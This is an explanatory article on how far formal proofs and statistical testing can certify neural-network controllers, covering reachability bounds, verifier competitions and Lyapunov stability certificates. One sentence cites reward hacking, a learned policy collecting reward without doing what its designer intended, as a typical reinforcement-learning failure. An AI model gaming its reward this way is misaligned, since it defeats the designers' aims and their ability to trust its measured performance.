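# Proven Robustness and Tested Reliability in Learned Control: What Formal Guarantees Can and Cannot Certify

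## Learned controllers and the two ways to trust them

A learned controller is a neural network that controls a physical system. It takes in measurements and outputs commands to motors, valves or control surfaces. It computes these commands using numerical weights, often thousands or millions of them, which a training algorithm has adjusted, whereas an engineer would once have written a formula. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous vehicles, robotic manipulation and power system regulation among the applications.

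People can tell little from a network's weights about what it will do in a situation it has not met, so they need another basis for trusting it. One possible basis is a mathematical proof, which covers every case in a stated model of the machine. The other is a record of trials, in simulation, in a laboratory or in service, which covers the cases that occurred. Researchers mainly disagree about how much each can establish, and how much designers must restrict a controller before anyone can prove things about it.

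### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they use the same word for the equations that stand for it. The plant's condition at one moment (its position and speed, say) is its state, x. At each time step the controller receives the state, or a measurement of it, and computes an action u. The plant then moves to a new state under the combined effect of the action and a disturbance w, such as a gust of wind. In symbols:

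xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ), with uₜ = π(xₜ)

Here f is the model of the plant and π is the controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop, a single rule that maps each state to the next.

These systems are hard to analyse because they run in a feedback loop. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, points out that the network's output at one step influences its input at the next, so any looseness in an estimate of the output compounds from step to step. Checking the network in open loop avoids this difficulty but leaves out most of what we want to know about the system. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug delivery system, likewise notes that tools that verify a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time.

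### How controllers learn

Reinforcement learning proceeds by trial and error. The policy acts, a reward function scores what happens, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards actions that led to higher scores. Everett gives the usual measure of how good it is to take action a in state s:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + … ]

This is the expected sum of future rewards r, where a factor γ, normally below 1, discounts later rewards. The E makes this an average, so a policy can have an excellent average and still crash from a few rare states.

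Imitation learning needs no reward. A person or an older controller performs the task, and training fits the network to the recorded pairs of measurement and action. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a small error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the policy drifts away from the recorded paths. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking, where the policy collects reward without doing what the designer wanted, as a typical failure of reinforcement learning, and overfitting, where the policy matches its examples but does poorly elsewhere, as a typical failure of imitation learning.

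Developers also combine the two. Gao and colleagues' Real-Time EXPO-FT pairs a large, slow robot policy with a small, fast network trained by reinforcement learning to correct the policy's actions. On four real-world tasks with 30 trials each, the policy trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in 50 of 120 trials, and the combined system succeeded in 116. The online practice took at most ten minutes. The gain is large, but it is not due to reinforcement learning alone, because the way the robot executed its actions had also changed. As is usual in this field, the evidence is a count of successes under the conditions of the trials.

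### Two forms of claim

A formal guarantee has this shape:

*For every starting state in a set X₀, and every sequence of disturbances from a set W, the run of the model f under the policy π meets the requirement φ over the time span T.*

Manganaris and colleagues put nearly all verification of robot policies into this "for all" form. A common requirement is what Everett calls a reach-avoid property. The reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can enter from the given starts, must lie entirely inside a goal region at the last step and must not touch a forbidden region at any step. T can be a fixed number of steps or infinite, and the two cases require different mathematics.

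A reliability claim looks like this:

*When operating conditions come from a distribution D, the controller fails in at most a fraction p of runs, at confidence level 1 − α.*

To support such a claim, a tester draws conditions independently from D, runs the controller in each, and computes an interval for the true performance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) uses this setup. The confidence level describes the procedure, so if the tester repeated it many times, at most a fraction α of the resulting intervals would miss the true performance. A small number of trials supports only a weak claim. Gao and colleagues calculate that after 20 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 13.9%, at 95% confidence. This bound does not cover conditions that differ from those of the tests.

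Either kind of claim can be true and worthless. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* notes that the interval from 0 to 1 always contains the true success rate. Similarly, if the set X₀ contains only the target state and no disturbance is allowed, many bad controllers will satisfy a formal guarantee. Readers should therefore check the sets and distributions behind either kind of claim before looking at its conclusion.

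### Verifiers, certificates and falsification

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a formal guarantee. It has three possible results, which the software that Li and colleagues present labels "verified", "falsified" and "unknown". How far to rely on these results depends on whether the verifier is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, and complete, meaning that it can prove everything that is true. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) defines a verifier as complete if it never returns "unknown" and the property really fails whenever it returns "false". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Completeness takes computing time, and Kwiatkowska and Zhang report that incomplete methods, which work with approximations of the network, scale better.

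In practice, one tool combines several methods. Li and colleagues' software usually starts with a quick search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes guaranteed bounds on the relevant quantity over the whole set of states. If those bounds are too loose, it splits the set into smaller and smaller pieces and bounds each one. This last stage counts as complete, but it runs under a time limit and returns "unknown" if time runs out. An "unknown" therefore gives the user no information about the controller, because the property may be false, or it may be true but take too long to prove.

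Some proofs use a certificate, a function of the state whose checked properties imply that the closed loop is stable or safe. The best-known example is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that decreases at every step. Certificates are useful because they let a verifier prove a property of endless runs by checking a condition on a single step.

Falsification is a directed search for a run that violates the requirement, and one such run is enough to refute a "for all" claim. An overview by the Stanford AI Lab distinguishes this from estimating the probability of failure, which bears on a reliability claim. Both methods can treat the controller as a black box, which is an advantage when a network is too large for proof. However, Manganaris and colleagues state that a search that finds no counterexample does not guarantee correctness, and the Stanford overview lists as an open question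 how sure one can then be that the system is safe.

### The one-state example

A system with a single number for its state is small enough to solve by hand, and it already shows most of these distinctions. The plant is

next x = a·x + u + w, with a = 1.2

The target is x = 0. Without control the plant is unstable, because every step multiplies the distance from the target by 1.2. The controller is a network with two neurons. Each neuron computes the function ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and together they give

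u = −clip(x), where clip(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron contributes x + 1 and the second contributes 0, so clip(x) = x. Above 1, the second neuron cancels any further increase from the first, so clip(x) stays at 1. Below −1, both neurons contribute 0 and clip(x) stays at −1. These weights weren't learned, but the network has the same kinds of components as a trained one. Everett mentions adding two ReLUs at the end of a network as the standard way to represent control limits.

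Such limits are physical. In *Stabilization of discrete-time linear systems with saturating actuators using sliding modes*, Corradini, Cristofaro and Orlando (2011) used a twin-rotor rig whose power board could supply 12 volts in either direction. They limited the voltage to 7 volts after sudden command changes damaged the electronics.

Now set w = 0 and follow a run. If |x| is at most 1, the controller subtracts the whole of x, the next state is 1.2x − x = 0.2x, and the state shrinks to a fifth at every step. If x is greater than 1, the controller can subtract only 1, and the next state is 1.2x − 1. This rule leaves one point where it is: x = 5, since 1.2 × 5 − 1 = 5. Measured from that point,

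5 − (next x) = 1.2 × (5 − x)

so the gap between the state and 5 grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. For a start between 1 and 5 the gap is positive. As it grows the state falls, and it must eventually drop to 1 or below. It cannot overshoot to the negative side on the way, because 1.2x − 1 is more than 0.2 whenever x is more than 1. From there the factor of 0.2 takes it to zero. Negative starts behave as mirror images. Every start with |x| below 5 therefore returns to zero, a start at exactly 5 stays there for ever, and from any start above 5 the state runs away.

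| Start | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 4.9 | 4.381 | 1.166 | 0.000 |
| 4.99 | 4.938 | 4.617 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5.01 | 5.062 | 5.383 | 19.698 |

The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its target, is therefore the open interval from −5 to 5. No network could enlarge it, because with any action between −1 and 1, a state x of 5 or more moves to at least 1.2x − 1, which is at least x, so the state never decreases. By the same argument, the limit for any a above 1 is 1/(a − 1).

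The null controllable region is the set of states that a limited actuator can steer to the target. Hu (2001) studies this region for discrete-time linear systems in general. Here the simple clipped controller covers all of it. *Ball on a beam* (2010) reaches a similar result for a ball on a tilting beam, whose linear model has one unstable component. Feedback on that component, clipped at the actuator's limit, makes the linear model's region of attraction as large as possible.

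### What a proof and a batch of tests would each report

The hand calculation is itself a proof that, for a = 1.2 and w = 0, every start with |x| < 5 converges to zero. An automatic verifier that uses approximations might prove this only for |x| ≤ 4 and return "unknown" for |x| between 4 and 5. This gap between what the verifier can prove and what is true is called conservatism. If the claim is extended to all starts up to 5.1, a complete verifier would return "falsified", with a start such as 5.05 as the witness. It is also easy to prove an open-loop property, that the network's output stays between −1 and 1 for any input, but this property holds even for a run that starts at 6 and diverges.

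The time span also changes the answer. If the system must be within 1 of the target after 20 steps, only starts with |x| up to about 4.896 qualify, so the guarantee for |x| < 5 holds in the long run but not over 20 steps. Similarly, a tester who draws starts uniformly between −5 and 5 and scores each run at step 20 will record failures in about 2% of runs, though all of them would have returned with more time. This shows why it is useful to follow Gao and colleagues' advice that an evaluation should state its time limit along with its criterion for success.

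Suppose next that the runs are long enough and that starts are drawn uniformly from −5.05 to 5.05. The true failure rate is then just under 1%, so a batch of 20 tests will have no failures about 82% of the time, and a batch of 100 about 37% of the time. The claim that fewer than 1% of runs fail is correct, even though some starts in this range do not return. Even a failure rate of exactly zero would not prove that every start returns. If starts are drawn uniformly from −5 to 5, endpoints included, only the two endpoints fail, and the probability of drawing either is zero. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that probabilistic guarantees are more feasible for complex systems but may miss rare events. A falsifier does better than random tests here because it can search for starts that give larger final states, which leads it to the edge of the range.

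A valid guarantee also does not imply a low failure rate. If the system with the proven guarantee for |x| < 5 is used where starting states are spread evenly from −10 to 10, half of all runs fail, even though the proof is still valid. The proof also doesn't cover disturbances that it assumes will not occur. From a start of 4.9, a single push of w = 0.2 at the first step moves the state to 5.08, and it never returns, even without another push. To conclude from the guarantee that the failure rate is zero, one needs to know that the real plant matches the model and that the starting states and disturbances in actual use stay inside the sets used in the proof. The proof assumes both, so the evidence for them has to come from measurement.

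## Proofs over a limited time: bounding every possible run

A hand calculation was enough for the one-state example because its runs follow a simple rule, but nobody can write down every run of a real plant controlled by a trained network. For each time step, a verifier computes a set guaranteed to contain the state, whatever the starting state and disturbance. If none of these sets overlaps the forbidden region, no run enters it within the time limit. The computed sets are usually larger than the true reachable sets, and most of the technical work goes into reducing this overestimate.

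### Interval bounds

The simplest method replaces each number in the calculation with a range. In the one-state example, suppose the starting state x lies between −1 and 1 and there is no disturbance. The first neuron receives x + 1, which lies in [0, 2], and passes it on unchanged. The second receives x − 1, which lies in [−2, 0], and outputs 0. So clip(x) lies in [−1, 1], and so does the action u. The plant's term, 1.2x, lies in [−1.2, 1.2]. Adding the ranges for u and 1.2x puts the next state in [−2.2, 2.2].

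This answer is sound, but the true range is [−0.2, 0.2], eleven times narrower. The ranges for u and 1.2x were both exact, so the addition made the result too wide. A next state of 2.2 would require x = 1 and u = 1, but the controller outputs −1 when x is 1. The interval for u contains every possible action but does not record which state produces it. Losing this link is serious in feedback control, because the controller works by making u cancel x.

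Each time the calculation is repeated, the half-width of the interval grows by a factor of 2.2, so after ten steps the method can only place the state within ±2,656, when it is really within about ±0.0000001. Better bounds on the network alone would not help much. Even with the exact answer to the open-loop question, that u always stays between −1 and 1, a half-width of r would become 1.2r + 1 at the next step, giving 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 after one, two and three steps. By the third step, the computed set would contain states from which runs really do diverge.

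### Linear bounds

The remedy is to bound each quantity by two linear functions of the starting state, one from below and one from above, and to put in numbers only at the end. CROWN, an algorithm from 2018, does this for neural networks. For a neuron ReLU(z) whose input z lies between ℓ and h, Li and colleagues give three cases:

- If h ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If ℓ ≥ 0, the output is exactly z.
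- If ℓ < 0 < h, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ), for any α from 0 to 1.

For starting states between −1 and 1, both neurons of the one-state example fall under the exact cases. The first outputs x + 1 and the second outputs 0, so u = −x and the next state is 1.2x − x = 0.2x. This gives the true range, [−0.2, 0.2]. The terms 1.2x and −x partly cancel because the verifier keeps both as functions of the same x when it adds them.

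With starts between −2 and 2, each neuron may be on or off, and the third case applies to both. The plant subtracts the first neuron's output, so an upper bound on the next state needs a lower line for that neuron. It needs an upper line for the second neuron, whose output the plant adds. This gives

next x ≤ 1.2x − α(x + 1) + (x + 2)/4 + 1

With α = 1, the right-hand side is 0.45x + 0.5, which is at most 1.4, the true maximum. With α = 0, it is 1.45x + 1.5, which can reach 4.4, no better than plain intervals. Both bounds are sound, so the verifier can search for the slope that gives the tightest bound. The alpha-beta-CROWN software does this by gradient ascent, adjusting the slopes of all the neurons together.

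As Li and colleagues describe it, the algorithm works backwards through a deep network from the output. It replaces the last layer of neurons with lines and multiplies through the weights to get bounds in terms of the layer before, then repeats this until it reaches the input. The sign of each weight determines whether the upper or the lower line applies. One pass takes about as much computation as calculating a gradient in training. The algorithm also needs ℓ and h for every neuron, and running the same procedure with that neuron as the output gives the tightest values. The same calculation can include plant equations, because sines, products and other common operations also have linear bounds.

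### Branch-and-bound

A straight line approximates a function poorly if the function bends in both directions. Suppose the one-state system must never drop by more than 1 in a single step, for any start between −4 and 4. The drop is x − (next x) = clip(x) − 0.2x. Its largest value is 0.8, at x = 1, so the requirement holds. But one pass of linear bounds, even with the best slope, proves only that the drop is at most 1.925, so the verifier returns "unknown".

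Splitting the set at 0 solves the problem. For starts between −4 and 0, the second neuron is always off, and the linear bound on the drop is 0. For starts between 0 and 4, the first neuron is always on, and a slope of α = 0.8 for the second neuron gives a bound of exactly 0.8. Both bounds are below 1, which proves the claim.

Branch-and-bound, the last stage of alpha-beta-CROWN, automates this. The verifier keeps a list of boxes it has not yet proved, computes bounds for a batch of them, removes those that pass and cuts the rest in two. Every box needs the same arithmetic, which suits a graphics processor (GPU), and Li and colleagues report that theirs can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. They usually cut the side with the largest product of length and slope in the linear bound, because the bound is most sensitive to that side. Cutting the longest side is simpler. The software can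 also split on a neuron, assuming it is on in one branch and off in the other.

Splitting takes more computation as the number of state variables grows. Halving every side of a box once gives 2 pieces with one state variable and 4,096 with twelve. Checking a ReLU network is also NP-complete in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

### From one step to many

Reachability analysis repeats the one-step calculation, using the set computed for one step as the starting set for the next. For the one-state example, linear bounds with the best slopes lose no precision over these steps. Starting states within ±4 lead to states within ±3.8, then ±3.56, then ±3.27, which matches the hand calculation.

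With two or more state variables, boxes introduce another source of overestimation. If a plant rotates its state by 45 degrees around the origin at every step, a square of starting states becomes a diamond after one step, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has sides √2 times as long as the square's. The next step rotates that whole box, so the growth repeats. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the box's sides are 16 times too long. This is called the wrapping effect.

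A zonotope avoids it. This is a set of the form

c + λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + …, with every λ between −1 and 1

where c is the centre and the g's are vectors. To turn a zonotope, the verifier turns c and each g, and the result is exact. Zonotopes also keep the link between state and action. If x = λ₁, then u = −λ₁ and the next state is 0.2λ₁. Where a neuron or a plant equation is not linear, the verifier adds a new term, with its own λ, to cover the error.

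Most physical plants move continuously, while the network usually issues a command at fixed intervals and holds it in between. The verifier therefore also has to enclose the solutions of a differential equation between commands. A common tool is the Taylor model, a polynomial in the starting state and time plus a small interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how current tools combine these techniques. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models of the plant with CROWN's linear bounds on the network. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which the λ's may be multiplied together so that the set can have curved sides. A fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes.

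All of these methods add a little error at each step, and the closed loop then acts on the error as it does on the state. Suppose a verifier for the one-state example adds 0.01 to the upper edge of its set at every step. Near the target this is harmless, because each step shrinks the earlier error to a fifth and the total never exceeds 0.0125. Above 1, the controller is at its limit, and each step multiplies the earlier error by 1.2. The upper edge then follows the rule 1.2x − 0.99, which has its fixed point at 4.95 instead of 5. A real run from 4.96 returns to zero, but the computed upper edge from the same start rises to 5.33 after 20 steps and to 19.6 after 40. A correct simulation would therefore show a stable system, while a correct verifier would show a set that keeps growing.

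### The 2026 competition on closed loops

The best public comparison of these tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition with a category for neural-network controllers. In 2026, the four tools ran on 12 benchmark tasks on the same 64-core server. The plants have 2 to 12 state variables, and the proofs must cover time spans of 0.4 to 40 seconds. The networks are small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The table shows how many seconds three of the tools needed for each proof. It covers tasks that at least one of the three proved and tasks that remain open.

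| Task | States | Time span | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | no proof |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
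| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | no proof |
| CartPole, full starting set | 4 | 10 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |

The organisers do not intend the competition as a ranking. The teams chose settings for each task, so a new user should not expect the same times. The proofs also cover starting sets of very different sizes. In the cruise-control task, the lead car can start anywhere in a range of 20 units of distance. In the unicycle task, the starting set is only 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 wide in heading and speed.

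The quadrotor is the largest system in the table, with twelve states. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and must bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 boxes and took almost an hour, but it can use a GPU, and the description of the shared server lists none. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundred times narrower, although the controller appeared correct on the full set in simulations. The task is easier than it sounds for a system with twelve states, because six of them, the angles and rotation rates, always start at exactly zero.

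Docking has only four states and simple plant equations, but no tool has proved it. The spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

In CORA's analysis, the simulated runs look stable while the reachable set explodes. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear requirement, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set also leaves very little room for error. At its worst corner, both positions are 70 and both velocities are 0.28, which gives a speed of 0.396 against a limit of 0.403. A 2% overestimate of the speed would make a proof impossible there. JuliaReach proved the task with the starting velocities halved, which lowers the speed at that corner to 0.198.

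CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, appears as verified in CORA's list of results, but with an asterisk. CORA proved it only after cutting each starting range to 40% of its length. CartPole has four state variables, so this leaves 2.6% of the original starting volume. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 steps, compared with 50 for the quadrotor. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets too loose.

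The navigation task gives the cleanest comparison between controllers because its two networks have the same architecture and face the same requirement. A robot that starts near (3, 3) must avoid a square obstacle and be in a goal region after 6 seconds. The designers trained one network by ordinary reinforcement learning and the other on whole sets of states, a method meant to make proofs easier. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first network and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach cut the starting set into 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second, and JuliaReach could verify only the second. Both controllers are safe over the stated set, so these results reflect how hard each one is to prove safe. The task has only one network of each kind, so the results don't show how large the effect of the training usually is.

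The double-pendulum task also has two controllers, which the organisers label "less robust" and "more robust", but the results do not show which is better because each was tested against a different requirement. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved the less robust one safe, in 67 and 825 seconds, and CORA returned "unknown". All three found a violation by the more robust one. The less robust controller must keep all four states between −1.7 and 2 for 1 second, while the more robust one must keep them between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds. Both start with every state between 1.0 and 1.3, so the more robust one starts much closer to its upper limit.

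The violations themselves are reliable. CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the requirement, CORA encloses that single run with the same set-based methods, because rounding errors could make an ordinary simulation wrong. JuliaReach does something similar. The three tools also refuted the airplane task, which has 12 states. In that task the aircraft may start with its angles at the limit of 1.0, so we learn little from the violation about how the controller behaves in milder conditions.

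Assumptions outside the network can change the answer too. VerticalCAS is a collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. It consists of nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft is descending with another aircraft about 130 feet below it, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten one-second steps. An advisory leaves the pilot some choice of acceleration, and tools that could not handle every choice used a rule to pick one.

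| Initial descent (ft/s) | Pilot takes the middle acceleration | Pilot takes the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agree on all eight cases, and each took less than half a second per case. At 22.5 feet per second, whether the system passes depends entirely on the assumption about the pilot. Even the second rule does not cover every pilot, because the acceleration that looks worst at one step also affects later advisories and may not be the worst over the whole run. The aircraft begin 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so a violation during these ten seconds means they are too close in altitude, but not necessarily close to a collision.

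The timing of the control loop can matter as much. In the benchmarks, the network acts at intervals and holds its command in between, but the immrax tool models it as acting continuously. The other three tools proved that the network meets the single-pendulum requirement when it acts every 0.05 seconds. For the same network acting continuously, immrax found a run that does not reach the required range in time.

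The tasks and the server were the same as in 2025, so the results also show a year's progress. Returning tools proved and refuted essentially the same cases as before. JuliaReach became much faster, with its proof time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14. The docking task remained unsolved.

### Networks examined alone

VNN-COMP is a larger annual competition for open-loop questions, such as whether every input in a given box leads to an allowed output. Many of its tasks concern image classifiers, but some come from control. One set uses 45 networks that advise aircraft on turns. Early verification runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and the organisers now allow 116 seconds per question.

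Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that alpha-beta-CROWN won that year with 2,575 questions solved, ahead of NeuralSAT with 2,437. It won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Of these, 1,982 were proofs and 1,182 were counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

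A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what branch-and-bound adds. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds with optimised slopes, using the same software library as alpha-beta-CROWN, but it never splits a problem into smaller ones. It solved 1,551 questions and found 544 proofs. Part of the gap between it and alpha-beta-CROWN arises because SuperSimple produced results on fewer benchmarks.

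The networks in VNN-COMP can be far larger than those in ARCH-COMP. The largest has 138 million parameters, though in some of the questions about it only a single pixel can vary. An open-loop question also involves only one pass through the network, rather than the 50 or 500 consecutive passes in a closed loop, so success at this scale is weak evidence that closed loops of similar size can be verified.

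VNN-COMP also tests whether the verifiers are sound in practice. A tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and gains 10 for a correct one. In 2026 Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum, 1 from alpha-beta-CROWN, and none from Vibecheck or the third-placed tool, PyRAT. A new tool, Agate, had 955, and its author reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. These counts include violations that a tool reported without a valid counterexample, so they are not all false proofs. But a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds the counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore contain questions with known answers, including some where the designers hid a counterexample. In the longer term, the organisers want each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

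Rounding also causes problems, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers run networks with limited precision. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the requirement on one machine but not on another. They scored the competition twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. A tool called SobolBox had 55 wrong answers under the strict scoring and 437 with the tolerance. For 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output meets the conditions for a violation only to within 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets full points, but a rival that reported a proof loses no points. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since borderline cases can still depend on the software and hardware that run the network.

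## Proofs of stability with no time limit

Reachability proofs cover only a fixed length of time, but a controller that keeps a pendulum upright or a drone in the air needs a proof with no time limit. The standard method, which Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892, uses an energy-like certificate called a Lyapunov function.

### The Lyapunov conditions

Suppose the closed loop moves a state x to g(x), and the target is x*. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require three things of V on a set S:

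- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) for every x in S, where κ is a fixed positive number

The last condition means that V falls by at least a fraction κ at every step. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. This follows only if the run stays in S, because the condition may fail elsewhere. S must therefore be invariant, meaning that no run that starts in S ever leaves it.

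A sublevel set, which contains all states with V(x) below some number ρ, has this property automatically. If V is below ρ now and falls during the step, it is still below ρ afterwards, so the next state is also in the set and the condition applies again. In this way one check of a single step covers every later step too. (A barrier function, a related certificate, proves only that runs never enter a forbidden region.)

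Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN work on boxes, so in practice S is the part of a box B where V is below ρ. Yang and colleagues have the verifier prove one statement for every x in B:

either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) is in B

For the one-state example, V = x² works. Where |x| ≤ 1, V falls to 4% of its value at each step. Where |x| is between 1 and 5, V still falls, though more slowly, because the state moves towards zero without crossing it. At |x| = 5, V stays the same, and beyond that it rises. With ρ = 25, V therefore proves convergence from every start with |x| < 5, which is the whole region of attraction.

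This argument only requires V to fall, however slightly. With κ = 0.1, a verifier can certify only |x| up to about 3.98, because V falls too slowly beyond that point. With κ = 0.01, the limit is 4.88. Guaranteeing a faster return to the target therefore shrinks the region that can be certified.

The "either" in the verifier's statement also matters. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box. In the one-state example, that requirement fails on the box from −6 to 6, even though a valid proof exists inside it. When Yang and colleagues applied the older requirement to a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, their search found violations throughout training.

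Lyapunov functions can also deal with disturbances. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues lets V rise by an amount that depends on the disturbance, and proves that runs stay in the set if this amount never exceeds κρ. For the one-state example, take V = |x| and κ = 0.05. Then

|next x| ≤ 0.95·|x| + |w|

holds for |x| up to 4, so a run that starts there stays there as long as every push w is at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. No larger push would do, since a push of 0.2 at x = 4 gives 4.8 − 1 + 0.2 = 4. Without disturbances the region reached to 5, so protection against these pushes costs a fifth of it.

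In continuous time the state moves with velocity f(x), and V falls if ∇V(x)·f(x) is negative, where ∇V is the gradient of V. The verifier must also show that runs cannot leave the box.

### Training the controller and V together

Engineers can calculate a V for a linear closed loop, but no general recipe exists for nonlinear ones. Researchers therefore often train V as a second neural network alongside the controller. Training uses a finite sample of states, and V may break the conditions somewhere between them. Counterexample-guided synthesis deals with this in a loop:

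1. Train the controller and V on the sample, with a penalty for each violation of the conditions.
2. Search for states that still violate them.
3. Add those states to the sample and train again.
4. When the search finds nothing, ask a verifier for a proof.

Several earlier groups used a slow solver to search for violations in every round of training. Yang and colleagues instead start from many random states and move each one in the direction that increases the violation, keeping it inside the box. This search needs only gradients, and the slow proof runs once, after training.

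They also build some of the conditions into the formulas. Their controller is

u = clamp(φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*)

where φ is the network, u* is the action that holds the plant at the target, and clamp applies the actuator limits. The action at the target is u* whatever the weights are. Similarly, the formula for V makes it zero at the target and positive elsewhere. A further term in the training penalises chosen states that lie outside S, which pushes S to grow.

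With this method the group proved stability for controllers that do not have access to the whole state. One balanced a pendulum using only its angle. Another flew the planar quadrotor at a constant height using six lidar rays. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from these measurements. The proof must also cover the estimation errors, which doubles the quadrotor's variables from four to eight. The networks were small, with two or three hidden layers of eight neurons.

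The loop can fail if it starts from a poor controller, because new violations appear faster than training removes them. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) adds an earlier stage based on a theorem by Vladimir Zubov. In its simplest form, the method adds up the state's distance from the target over the whole run, and the region of attraction is the set of starts for which this total is finite. In the one-state example, the total is 1.25 from a start of 1, 24.4 from 4, 146 from 4.99 and infinite from 5.

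The method maps this total to the range from 0 to 1 and trains V to match it, which gives a running estimate of the region's boundary. It then draws training states from both sides of this estimated boundary and enlarges the training box to include every state that converging runs visit.

In an experiment on balancing a pole on a cart, controllers trained with only the first stage always passed the simulation test, but none passed the formal check. The counterexample loop alone produced no controller that passed either test. Using both stages produced a controller with a stability proof on every attempt.

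### The neighbourhood of the target

States closest to the target are the hardest to verify, because V and its decrease both approach zero there. Near zero in the one-state example, V = x² decreases by 0.96x² per step. If the verifier's bounds are off by 0.0001, it can prove this decrease only for |x| above 0.0102. Verifiers therefore allow a small tolerance or leave out a neighbourhood of the target, and both weaken the claim.

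The example code in the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and a tolerance of one millionth:

V(g(x)) < 0.9·V(x) + 0.000001

Repeating this step brings V down to about 0.00001, but not necessarily to zero. With V = x², this guarantees that the state ends up within about 0.003 of the target. The factor 0.9 is essential, because with a factor of 1 the tolerance would let V rise by almost a millionth at every step indefinitely.

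A check that leaves out a neighbourhood of the target can pass a controller that misses the target. If a fault adds 0.001 to every action in the one-state example, runs settle at 0.00125 instead of 0, but V still falls for every |x| from 0.01 to 4.9, so a check that leaves out |x| < 0.01 succeeds. Li and colleagues found larger errors of this kind in controllers that another group had released with its own stability method. One, for a mass pushed along a line, outputs 0.3733 at the target, where the correct action is zero, so the mass cannot rest there.

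The excluded set can also be much larger than intended. Yang and colleagues found a coding error in another group's verification of an aircraft model with six state variables. The code should have left out only states with all six variables below 0.1 in absolute value, but it left out every state with at least one variable that small. In a box where each variable ranges from −1 to 1, it therefore checked 0.9⁶, or 53%, of the volume. After the other group corrected the code, training for this system no longer succeeded.

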